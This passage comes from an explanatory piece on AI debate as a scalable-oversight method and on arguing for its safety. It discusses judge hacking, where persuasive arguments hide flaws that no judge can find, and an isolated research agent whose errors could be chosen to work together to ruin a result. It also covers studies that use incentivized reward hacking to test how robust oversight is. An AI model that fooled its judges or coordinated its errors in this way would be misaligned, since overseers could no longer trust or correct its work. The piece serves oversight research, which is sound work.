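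Judge hacking threatens the second claim. Even perfect play leads to honest answers only if the human verdicts, or a model's imitation of them, are right often enough and the rules prevent arguments whose flaws nobody can find. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to prevent such arguments, and it predates the correction of that protocol's main theorem.

The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. Buhl and colleagues imagine an agent that works in a data centre with no outside connection for about 12 hours, returns something like a research paper, and is then reset. If it takes 10,000 actions and 1% of them are wrong, the 100 bad actions might only waste computing time if they are scattered, but could ruin a result if they are chosen to work together. An average error rate from a set of test problems doesn't distinguish between these cases.

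They concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong argument of this kind. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* still found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

Nearly all the evidence a developer could offer today would come from tasks with known answers. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* recommends explaining which weakness of the evaluator a protocol compensates for, and why it would also do so on the real task. Someone judging a proposed law, for example, has to read it closely, predict its effects and decide whether those effects serve its purpose. An AI critic can help a hurried reader by pointing to an overlooked clause, much as it pointed to the overlooked word in the Codenames game. It may do little for a reader who is biased about which effects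 are desirable.

A developer could partly test whether a debate protocol transfers between fields by settling its rules on mathematics and then using them unchanged in medicine, where experts can grade the answers, though slowly. If the judge remained reliable, the developer would have some reason to trust the protocol in other fields where experts can check the work. For tasks beyond every expert, no one could grade the result, so the developer would have to rely on the explanation of why the protocol works.
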